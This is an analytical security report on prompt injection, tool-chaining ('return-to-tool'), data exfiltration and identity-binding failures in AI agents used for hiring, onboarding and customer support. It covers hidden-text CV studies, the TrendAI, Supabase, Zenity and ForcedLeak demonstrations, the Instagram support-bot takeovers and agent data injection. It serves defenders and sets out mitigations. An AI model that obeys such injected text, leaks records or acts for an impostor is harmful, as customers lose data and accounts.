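| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.3–40.7% | 14.5–25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.7–30.7% | 7.0–10.9% |

Even the least effective type of text must have worked on GPT-5 Mini at least 77% of the time at minimal reasoning. The model was far more resistant at high reasoning, but more reasoning did not help every model. When the text came at the start of the profile's "About" section, it worked on the open-weight GPT OSS 120B 33.0% of the time at low reasoning and 32.2% at high.

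Success rates also varied among the four types of text. With Llama 3.1 8B, hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job requirements succeeded in 49.0% of cases, compared with 26.8% for invented work experience, 17.9% for direct instructions and 9.2% for hidden keywords. The order was the same for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Relaxed requirements and invented experience therefore succeeded more often than direct instructions, at least with these small models. For a bank, the equivalent of the most successful type would be a document that misstates the bank's acceptance rules.

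Mu and colleagues report that the one-line rule reduced attacks by 10.1% but increased false rejections by 12.5%. In onboarding, a false rejection means that an honest customer cannot open an account. All these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. But the rates differed between settings of the same model, so a bank has good reason to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

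### What a human reviewer would see

Even when an analyst makes the decision, hidden text can influence it through the agent's summary. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026), two versions of the model Qwen 3 30B compared three invented candidates for a data science job. Without hidden text, both recommended a candidate with a PhD in computational linguistics. Wirth then hid instructions in the CV of a business graduate whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier, and both recommended him.

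The standard version credited him with Python experience that was not in his CV, an error a careful recruiter could catch. With the simpler of two sets of instructions, the reasoning version argued for him on the grounds that he was a native German speaker and the job was in Mannheim. That recommendation is harder to fault, because the facts are true and only the weight given to them is wrong. Wirth describes individual outputs and measured no success rates. Still, the example suggests that an analyst who checks a summary only for false statements could miss the manipulation. To catch it, the analyst would need to read the original documents and form their own view.

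Another possible defence is to put markers around the applicant's text and tell the model never to follow instructions between them. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this on 104 synthetic CVs. Every attack succeeded without defences, 16.7% succeeded with filters alone, and none succeeded once markers separated the CV from the instructions. However, the screener was a simulation built to obey only instructions outside the markers, so the perfect score follows from its design. Probe experiments by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell suggest that real models do not respect such boundaries reliably.

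Using software outside the model to block approval after a failed check also protects against hidden text. It doesn't help with judgments that have no score, such as whether an employer's letter explains a large deposit, and banks want agents partly to make those judgments.

### How often applicants try it

Job applicants already hide text in their CVs. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scanned 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. In the dataset that goes back further, the flagged share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

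Over 90% of the flagged CVs had hidden skills, job requirements or work history but no instructions. Such text can also influence older software that matches keywords. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports that almost all the hidden prompts it found in CVs were requests for a hiring recommendation or something similar, but that tool looks specifically for prompts.

The 1% figure could be too high or too low. Manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged CVs were probably false alarms. The researchers also inspected 100 CVs that their detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample that small cannot rule out hidden text in as many as 3% of cleared CVs. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring decisions. Their figures also don't show how many bank applicants hide text in their documents, since lying to a bank can have much more serious consequences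 than padding a CV.

Hidden text is easier to find in some document formats than in others. A PDF usually contains a text layer separate from the page's appearance, so software can compare what a person would see with what a machine extracts. One of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built works this way, and a bank could use the same method on PDF payslips and statements. A photograph of a passport has no text layer, so any text that OCR finds must be in the picture itself, even if it is too small or faint for a person to notice.

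### Does it help if the model reads the image itself?

Many current models can read images, so a bank could skip OCR and give the passport photo straight to the model. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared text and image inputs. They inserted instructions into the source documents for 191 question-answering tasks, then gave each document to six models, once as text and once as page images. Some instructions asked the model to add a marker after its answer, and others asked it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

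| Model | Added the marker: text | Added the marker: image | Replaced the answer: text | Replaced the answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0% |

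Every model followed fewer instructions in images than in text, but the difference varied widely. Replacing the answer is the closest of these tasks to changing an approval decision, and Qwen still replaced it for 78% of the images. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the format, since Haiku 5.5 followed very few instructions even in text.

Another test on Qwen is closer to the design of Park's pipeline. Liu and colleagues ran OCR on the page images and gave the model the resulting text. Qwen followed 70.96% of instructions to add a marker or change the answer's format when they were in the original text, 41.80% when they were in the OCR text and 1.11% when they were in the images. OCR errors removed some of the risk, but Qwen was still far more likely to follow an instruction in the OCR text than in the page image.

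The models could often read instructions that they didn't follow. Gemini correctly transcribed more than 90% of the instructions in images, but carried out only 38% of those to produce a marker. When the user gave permission to follow instructions in the document, Gemini followed all of them. An older test, *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), found that all its models could read text placed in a picture, but only the larger ones, such as GPT-4o, followed the instructions.

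The protection from using images is also fragile. Larger type and higher image resolution each raised Qwen's rate of replaced answers by more than 25 percentage points. This is a problem for onboarding because banks need sharp images to read small print and spot forgeries. Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. When an attacker could try up to eight versions of an instruction to add text, Qwen's gap between text and images shrank from 37 points to 3. GPT-5-nano still had a significant gap after eight tries.

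Images can also reduce accuracy. On questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's score with images was 62% of its score with text, although Haiku, Gemini and GLM lost no accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested question answering and gave the models no database tools, so their results cannot show how often an image-reading agent would have leaked the passport records. Such an agent would have the same privilege gap.

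Software often resizes a picture before an image-reading model receives it. The security firm Trail of Bits showed that attackers could exploit this resizing in several production systems, including Google Assistant. A bank that checks uploads for hidden text should therefore check both the file the applicant sent and the resized image the model receives.

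## How can a support ticket turn an agent's tools against its owner?

An attacker can write instructions to the model directly in a support ticket, without doctoring an image, because the agent receives the ticket as plain text. If the agent follows them, it can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. For example, an agent that is allowed to look up any order and reply to any ticket could leak a customer's data through two routine tool calls, by looking up that customer's order and then including the details in its reply to the attacker.

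An attacker can abuse an agent's tools by linking several calls together, which security researchers call tool chaining. A company that reviews its tools one at a time can easily overlook this. An agent with ten tools can make 100 different sequences of two calls and 1,000 of three, not counting the different arguments each call can take.

TrendAI uses the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which injected text makes an agent use its approved tools against the party it serves. Park compares them to return-oriented programming, an older attack on ordinary software in which an attacker who cannot add new code to a program strings together fragments of code already in it. A return-to-tool attacker uses the agent's approved tools in place of those fragments.

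### Secret tokens in a customer's ticket

TrendAI simulated a subscription software company. A triage agent read new tickets from a PostgreSQL database and wrote its replies to a comments table, which customers could see on the support site. The same database held a table of authentication tokens, session tokens and API keys, which let anyone who has them act as a user or program without a password. Customers couldn't read that table, but the agent's service account could. The agent reached the database through an MCP server designed to give it read-only access to everything.

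The attacker submitted a ticket with instructions in it. The agent then made one tool call that read every secret in the tokens table and another that wrote them into a comment on the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

The write should have failed, because the server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL refuses changes. But the server passed on whatever text the agent gave it, and PostgreSQL accepts several commands in one message, so a query could end the transaction and then make changes. The server's database account had write permission, so nothing else blocked those changes.

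People had long known about this flaw. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) covers most of its history, and TrendAI the rest.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The first version of the server comes out, with the flaw in it |
| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reports the flaw |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer reports it independently and supplies a patch |
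| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic, which wrote the server, fixes the source code and archives the project, but the downloadable packages keep the flaw |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic deprecates the server |
| 21 August 2025 | Datadog discloses the flaw publicly |
| 28 January 2026 | TrendAI reports the flawed package to Docker, which confirms the problem two days later and then removes the package |

The Docker package had more than 100,000 downloads, and Park writes of countless production deployments. The number of exposed companies was probably far smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. People kept using the project after it was archived. In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs still counted about 1,000 downloads a week from Docker and 21,000 from NPM, another distribution site.

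Other "read-only" servers have had similar flaws. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that crafted text could change data through Amazon's own PostgreSQL server for agents, because the server's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a worse flaw in the same product, which could let an attacker run operating system commands on the database's host machine if the company ran its own PostgreSQL and had given the agent's account very high privileges. The same update fixes both flaws. AWS advises companies to restrict the database account itself, so that the limit still applies if the server lets a harmful command through.

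TrendAI does not explain how its agent was supposed to post ordinary replies through a read-only server. A real company would probably give the agent a separate tool for replying. The attacker would then not need the flaw, because the agent could read the tokens with its permitted access and include them in its reply.

A case from July 2025 shows that the attack works without a flaw of this kind. The security firm General Analysis tested the MCP server of Supabase, a database provider. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent follows instructions contained in one ticket and copies a private table of tokens into a new message on that ticket. Pomerium, a security vendor, points out that the human support staff in this scenario had no access to sensitive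 tables, while the agent could run any query on any of them.

Supabase replies in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer has reported a leak through its server. It also denies that the server bypasses row-level security, the database feature that limits which rows an account can see. It concedes, however, that the agent in the test ran with higher privileges. The distinction makes little difference to an attacker, because an agent exempt from the limits can read the same rows as one that bypasses them.

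Willison notes that a read-only setting would have removed the attacker's way of getting the data out. That holds for a developer's agent, which has no reason to write to customers, but not for a support agent, which has to write to them all day.

### Damage without theft

TrendAI's encryption experiment shows that an attacker can do harm even if no data leaves the company. The experiment used a triage agent whose only task was to read each new ticket and set a priority. It ran on a regular timer without human supervision. The agent used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and had ordinary write access to a PostgreSQL database.

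After the attacker submitted a ticket through the public support form, the agent enabled PostgreSQL's encryption functions and encrypted every address in the email column of the customers table with a passphrase the attacker had chosen. Then it set the ticket's priority as usual. Its system instructions barred it from explaining database operations, so the operator saw only a reassuring final message. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords, and automatic emails bounced.

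TrendAI reproduced the attack with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It also worked on Claude Code and on an agent built with OpenAI's software kit, so the attack does not depend on OpenCode. TrendAI gives no success rate for any of the six models. All six are now old, and TrendAI accepts that newer models may refuse this particular text more often.

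The company can recover if it finds the passphrase or restores the addresses from a backup. TrendAI suggests searching for the passphrase in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, which the database uses to repair itself after a crash. This log normally records the changed data, not the word-for-word commands that TrendAI says it captures, so the passphrase is more likely to be in the logged copy of the attacker's ticket. A saved history of the agent's tool calls would also contain it. If staff have an earlier backup, they can also use the write-ahead log to restore the database to its state just before the attack.

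All of this works only if the log has been kept. Managed services such as Amazon RDS and Google Cloud SQL typically keep it for several days. A company that runs its own PostgreSQL has to turn on archiving, because a busy database may otherwise recycle the log within minutes or hours.

*Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of 2025 demonstrations by the security firm Zenity, describes an attack that is harder to notice than encryption. An attacker submitted a case through a company's web form. When a sales representative asked Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, about open cases, the assistant changed every contact's email address to one the attacker controlled. The company's messages to its customers would then go to the attacker, who could read them and pass them on. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on a fix.

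A tool can also do more than its name suggests. In December 2025, the security firm Tenable demonstrated this on a travel-booking agent made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent's tool for updating bookings could change the price as well as the customer's details. A chat message was enough to cut the price from $1,000 to $0.

### Customer records by return email

Zenity's best-known demonstration also involved Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Microsoft had promoted the product with a video about a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built. The agent read incoming emails, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right representative. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of that agent.

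Zenity's researchers emailed the replica and got it to disclose the names of its files and tools. Another email made it send back an entire internal file on customer accounts, and another made it fetch customer records from Salesforce and send those too. The replica, like McKinsey's agent, responded to email from any address, so nobody at the target company had to click or approve anything.

*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the replica was connected to a Salesforce test account and exposed no real records. The attack returned dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email, although Zenity Labs describes the result as the theft of the company's entire customer database. Zenity Labs estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,000 emails to copy 100,000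 records, and a company that monitors its agent's outgoing mail would have a fair chance of noticing.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. The emails from the demonstration no longer work. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix consists mainly of classifiers that recognise injected instructions and block them before the agent reads them. Zenity expects differently worded attacks to get through. It sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction, but the fix apparently did not change the agent's tools or its ability to email strangers.

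Mitchell writes that more than 3,500 other public-facing agents remain wide open to similar attacks. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports only finding more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. This is a weaker claim, since some of them may have had no valuable tools.

### What the attacks have in common

This kind of data theft needs three things: untrusted input, a privileged tool and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attack that only does damage doesn't need the third, as the table shows.

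| Demonstration | Untrusted input | What the agent's tools could reach | How data left, or what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI, tokens | Ticket | Secret tokens | Comment on the attacker's ticket |
| General Analysis, Supabase | Ticket | Every table | Message on the attacker's ticket |
| Zenity Labs, Copilot Studio | Email | Customer records | Reply by email |
| TrendAI, encryption | Ticket | Customer email addresses | No data left; the agent encrypted the addresses |
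| Zenity, Einstein | Web form | Contact details | Later messages would go to the attacker |
| Tenable, travel booking | Chat message | Booking records | No data left; the price fell to $0 |

A support agent usually has all three parts by design, because it has to read what strangers write, look up customer records and reply. Model Context Protocol's warning about combining individually harmless servers applies here, but a single server can also supply all three parts, as Willison observes Supabase's did.

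Data theft through an agent is hard to block because data can leave in many ways, some of which don't look like messages. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma Security had found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The attacker put instructions in the description field of a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent gathered customer data and requested an image from the attacker's server. In Noma's test, the request itself contained the stolen email addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. A server receives the full text of a request, so the attacker could collect the data whether or not the server returned an image.

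The registration of one domain on Salesforce's list of trusted domains had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce has since taken the domain back and now stops its agents from sending output to addresses outside the list.

That fix didn't block every way of getting data out. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (April 2026) described another Agentforce attack, in which text in a public form made the agent email out customer data. A similar attack on Microsoft Copilot started from a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. TechTarget reports that Salesforce addressed its flaw but emphasised settings that keep a human in the loop.

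*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) covers "SalesBleed", which followed in September. This time the data left through DNS, the system that finds the numerical address behind a domain name. Looking up a name sends it to a server that the domain's owner can control, so stolen data placed in the name reaches that server even if nobody opens the site. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data using an incoming email, this time in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers.

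Even if a company closed all these routes, a support agent could still put the data in its reply to the customer. Blocking unfamiliar destinations wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker is the customer the agent is supposed to answer.

### Is return-to-tool a new class of attack?

Park calls return-to-tool "a new class of attack" but also defines it as a subclass of indirect prompt injection, which is the more accurate description. The attacker's text reaches the model through indirect prompt injection, and this is dangerous because the agent can become what Hardy called a confused deputy. Pomerium describes the Supabase case as a classic example.

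Hardy's customer could choose only which file the compiler wrote to, but an attacker who controls what an agent reads can influence which tools it calls, in what order and with what arguments. The passport experiment showed that the attacker doesn't even have to know the tools' names. Park's comparison with return-oriented programming captures this difference well, but the difference comes from putting a language model in the deputy's position, and it applies to any agent with tools.

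The pattern predates 2026. The Supabase attack copied tokens into a support ticket a year before TrendAI published its account of doing almost the same thing. Trend Micro, the company behind TrendAI, also described a similar attack in 2025. In its article *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, a stored ticket makes a support agent email a file of customer data to an attacker, a technique Trend Micro calls "stored prompt injection". EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, PipeLeak, ShareLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak are security firms' names for much the same combination of parts in different products.

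The new name, return-to-tool, is useful in one respect, because it separates out the cases in which the agent calls a tool, where permissions can at least limit the damage. Hidden text in a CV, by contrast, can make a model recommend the wrong candidate without any tool call, and no database permission would prevent that.

Some confused deputy attacks need no injected text. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Beede reports on a month of authorised attacks against two agents in real use on Slack, an IT and security assistant and an assistant for software developers. Beede found that the agents carried out requests through service accounts with excessive privileges instead of using the permissions of the employee who asked. An employee could therefore ask an agent to do something the employee had no right to do, and the agent would do it.

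The other findings show that agents can mix up the people they serve. In Slack threads with several participants, an agent leaked Gmail and Zoom data that belonged to other employees. Access to GitHub, where developers store code, continued after a user explicitly disconnected it. Beede also tricked an agent into posting a phishing message in a channel that all staff could read. Colleagues might well trust the message because it came from the company's own assistant. The poster's abstract gives no success rates, but these were working company systems, whereas TrendAI and Zenity attacked systems they had built.

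### Why the usual defences miss it

A web application firewall checks for signs of an attack, such as fragments of code in a form field, and a ticket written in ordinary sentences has none. A stricter filter would also block honest customers, who write to support because they want something done.

Containers isolate a program from the rest of the machine, so an attacker who takes over the program cannot reach other programs or files. But the agent needs a database connection to do its job, so the company has to allow that connection out of the container. In both ticket experiments, the harmful calls went through this approved connection. Restricting outgoing network traffic wouldn't have helped TrendAI's imaginary company either, because the stolen tokens stayed inside its network until the attacker opened the support site like any other customer.

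Ordinary table permissions, set tightly, would have stopped both attacks. TrendAI argues that table-level permissions raise no alarm because the agent only touches tables it may use, but that was true in its experiments only because TrendAI had given the agents more access than their tasks required. An agent that answers tickets rarely needs a table of secret tokens. An agent that sets priorities needs to change one column of the tickets table and has no reason to write to the customers table.

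They would not have stopped the leaks in the passport experiment or the Copilot Studio demonstration, where the agents needed the customer records for their normal work.

Monitoring has a similar limit. Park points out that the audit log shows the agent performing routine operations under its own account, with no mention of the attacker. Software that compares each run with earlier ones could still detect a triage agent that suddenly opens the tokens table or rewrites every row of the customers table, because the agent has never done either before. It would have much more trouble detecting an agent that looks up customers all day and looks up the wrong one once.

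## How can a support agent be led to act for the wrong person?

A stranger may be able to take over someone's account just by asking the support agent for it. This happened on Instagram in the spring of 2026, and Meta said it affected 20,225 people.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta began widely rolling out its support assistant on 19 March 2026, according to an update to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). The attackers used the part of the service that helps people locked out of their accounts.

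Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the attack, released on Telegram by pro-Iranian hackers. The attacker used a connection that appeared to be near the owner's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asked it to link the account to a new email address, and the assistant sent a one-time code to that address. When the attacker typed the code into the chat, a button for resetting the password appeared, according to a news report quoted in Bruce Schneier's *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026). TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reports that no Meta employee or contractor took part in the chat.

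Meta's system seems to have treated the attacker's apparent location as evidence of identity. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* connects this with Meta's statement in December that its systems recognised people's usual devices and familiar locations "better than ever". But anyone can appear to be in another town by renting a connection there. According to MacRumors (2026), the system sometimes also asked for a selfie, and attackers used AI to pass this check.

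404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the hackers' claims coincided with takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Pro-Iranian images appeared on the White House and Space Force accounts. Meta confirmed the White House hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind the video claimed the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

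Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, disabled the tool that day and cancelled every reset link the flaw had produced, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again. Meta promised that the relaunched tool would compare any email address with the account's existing details before starting a reset. It also began a review of account recovery on its other platforms.

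The total of 20,225 people comes from the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which lists 30 of them in Maine and gives 19 June as the date Meta notified those affected. According to the Nebraska letter, which reports 37 people in that state, Meta counted users who met three conditions: someone had reset their password through the tool, they had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an outsider had probably entered their account. Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of these people may have reset their own passwords. If the national total uses the same definition, it also excludes people whose password an attacker changed but whose account was protected by two-factor authentication.

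### Where the reports conflict

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta says attackers could log in only to accounts without it, and the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against accounts that had it. Tangermann (2026), however, writes in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. He may mean the code that the assistant sent to the new address. That code was part of the reset, not a second factor the owner had set up.

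Meta's letter treats resetting the password and logging in as separate steps, which could reconcile most of the reports. An owner with two-factor authentication could find that their password no longer worked and reasonably conclude that someone had taken the account, even though the attacker never got in. This doesn't explain the report from Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, who said she lost a second account that did have two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. The attacker may have used another method in that case. Overall, the evidence suggests that two-factor authentication usually blocked the login but did not block the reset.

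According to the Maine filing, the breach began on 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it. MacRumors cites 404 Media for the claim that hackers had known of the flaw since March, and Tangermann writes that the flaw had existed for several months. Both rely on 404 Media's reporting, so they don't confirm each other. A start in March is possible, since 17 April may only be the earliest misuse that Meta found, but Meta has acknowledged only six weeks of misuse.

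Reports also differ on whether the attacks continued after Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the problem was fixed. More users reported losing their accounts the next day, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that the method still worked. Some claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that scripts could still reach the assistant behind it. In its letter four days later, Meta wrote that it had removed the vulnerable code from its live systems on 31 May.

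Meta's version is more likely, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The people on Telegram were selling stolen usernames, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Some owners probably had their accounts taken over earlier and noticed late. Meta was also sending password reset emails and security questions that week, which recipients could easily have mistaken for an attack. TechCrunch cautions that it is hard to know whether all the accounts were taken over with the same technique.

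### Was it persuasion or a missing check?

Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* reports that experts classed the attack as prompt injection. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compared it to fraud, saying that scams used to target people and now target agents. Schneier argues that Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class. He also argues that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this job.

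Willison (2026) argues that the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and blames Meta for connecting a chatbot to a process that let it skip through an entire account recovery. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift similarly told Reuters that Meta had let the model take privileged actions without privileged access controls.

Meta's explanation is closer to Willison's. It wrote that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that because of a bug in a separate code path, the system didn't check whether the email address matched the account. Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug instead of a product it is promoting. But its planned repair fits the explanation, since comparing two email addresses would not make a model harder to persuade.

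The missing check explains the takeovers better than persuasion does. Reuters mentions a car dealership's chatbot that someone tricked into selling an SUV for $1, which it wasn't built to do. Meta, however, had built its assistant to help people who said they were locked out, so the attackers were asking for a service it offered and didn't have to override its instructions. A web form would have had the same flaw if it had sent a reset link to whatever email address the visitor typed.

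Schneier's argument still applies to companies that rely on the model to refuse suspicious requests. Meta didn't say in its letter whether the assistant had instructions to question a new email address. If it did, it failed to follow them, and better instructions would only have lowered the failure rate. A comparison in ordinary code gives the same result however convincing the requester's story is.

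### How does this compare with tricking support staff?

The Next Web gives human help desks too much credit when it writes that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making such a change. TechCrunch notes that thieves of valuable usernames previously tricked the owners, took over their phone numbers or bribed insiders at telecom companies. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can manipulate support staff into giving access to someone's account, and that AI bots are just as eager to help.

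An attacker can repeat a trick far more easily on an AI agent than on human support staff. Staff can take only so many calls, and someone may become suspicious after hearing the same story several times in a week. An agent can hold many conversations at once, and may have no record in one conversation of what happened in the others. If all 20,225 cases were takeovers, they averaged about 460 a day over the 44 days. They were probably not spread evenly, because MacRumors reports that takeovers increased once the method became public.

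A company can also repair an agent faster than it can retrain thousands of people. Meta says it stopped the attack on the day it discovered it by switching off one tool. But it lacked an earlier warning. Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human, so people who might have noticed a pattern in the complaints were less likely to hear about them.

### What does a code prove?

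A one-time code shows that the person in the chat can read mail at a certain address, but not that the address belongs to the account. The company has to check that against its own records, and the check works only if the address was on file before the conversation began. Instagram's system confirmed that the attacker controlled the attacker's own mailbox and treated this as proof of owning the victim's account.

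Identity binding means tying the person making a request to the account it will affect. It requires evidence that the person controls a particular mailbox and that the mailbox belongs to the account. A username isn't evidence of either because it is public, and neither is a confident tone or a plausible location. If either fact is unproven, the agent's privilege gap exposes every customer.

Binding is straightforward when the customer has logged in, because the login identifies their account and the software that runs the agent's tools can supply that account itself. Suppose the tool for changing an email address has no field for an account name and always acts on the account in the current session. Even if Ana tricked the agent into treating her as somebody else, the tool would change only her own address.

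People who are locked out have no logged-in session. If they have also lost access to the mailbox on record, giving a new address doesn't prove that they own the account, so the company needs evidence that the owner set up earlier, such as a security key or a second phone number. It could ask for step-up authentication, meaning stronger proof of identity before a sensitive action. Some owners will fail any reasonable test, and a company that helps all of them will also let in some impostors.

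### Other ways to lose track of who is asking

Companies can make less obvious mistakes with identity. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes flaws that De Ceukelaire found in working support systems. The work, which he presented at DEF CON 34, earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay hackers to report flaws. The article gives no success rates, but several of the flaws would give an attacker the same result as in the Instagram case.

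Some support agents answer email and use the sender's address to decide whose account to open. The sender's software supplies the address that a reader sees, so an attacker can forge it. Mail servers can authenticate the sender, but in some systems the server checked one address while the agent used another from the same message to look up the account. The company should reject messages that fail authentication or give conflicting senders, use only the authenticated address for the lookup, and reply only to the address on record. Authentication shows only which mailbox a message came from. The mailbox's owner may not have written the message, because mail systems send some replies automatically. Account changes should therefore wait until the customer logs in and confirms them.

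Two programs may interpret the same email address differently, because the rules for addresses allow some odd forms. In one case, the mail system took an address to be the attacker's, while the customer database took part of it to be the victim's. The attacker proved their own identity and still received the victim's profile. The remedy is for one program to interpret the address once, reject unusual forms and pass on an internal customer number, so that later programs don't have to interpret the address.

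A similar mismatch can defeat a limit on guesses. If the system counts attempts separately for two spellings of one address, an attacker gets a fresh set of attempts at the same code by switching spellings. The company should count attempts against the account and cancel the code when they run out.

**Identity checks may be weaker by phone than in chat.** An attacker who runs out of guesses in the chat can call the company's automated phone line, which may not limit failed attempts. Some lines identify callers by their phone number, which attackers can fake. Others ask for facts such as a postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report taking over an account by trying them. A familiar voice isn't reliable proof either, because software can clone voices. All channels should share one count of failed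 attempts and require equally strong proof for the same action.

**A support agent can mistake a forged approval for a real one.** Email replies often quote earlier messages, and some support systems display each quoted passage as a separate message from its supposed author. An attacker can forge a message by inventing a quotation. In one example, the agent treated a made-up message from the support team as approval for a $4,200 refund. Approvals should come from a record that only authorised staff can write to, never from the text of the conversation.

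A human reviewer may miss the fraud because one email can contain two versions of its text, with the reviewer seeing a harmless request while the agent reads something else. Giving both of them the same plain text removes that difference. Outsiders can also manipulate the agent's reference material. De Ceukelaire posted a comment about a non-existent discount code on a company's forum, and the support agent later quoted it to customers as company information. The company could have prevented this by letting the agent draw only on pages written by its own staff.

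### Forging the data an agent trusts

The forged refund approval misstated who had said what. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a general form of this attack. In agent data injection, an attacker forges data that the agent trusts, such as a sender's name, without giving the agent any instruction. The agent continues its assigned task, but uses false information.

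An email tool, for example, returns each message as a set of labelled fields, with punctuation marking where each field starts and ends. The mail service fills in the sender field, so the agent has some reason to trust it, but the sender can write anything in the body. If an attacker writes a body that resembles the start of another message, the model may interpret the text as two emails, the second apparently from a colleague of the user, even though the software that handles the fields still processes it as one.

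Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary prompt injection in a formula. Let M be the model's output, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of U. The two attacks succeed when:

Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

Agent data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions, and in the second, as part of the trusted data. By this definition, invented work experience in a CV is not agent data injection, because the model still reads it as the applicant's own claim.

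Software can mark the attacker's punctuation as plain text, but this is less reliable than against SQL injection, because a language model has no strict rules for where a field ends. Choi and colleagues tried five kinds of altered or incorrect punctuation on GPT-5.2, and each succeeded in 36% to 43% of attempts.

In a support system, the model might mistake part of a customer's message for a second entry from the identity team, confirming that the customer passed every check. An agent that correctly followed the company's policy would then change the email address. This example is hypothetical, since Choi and colleagues did not attack a customer support agent.

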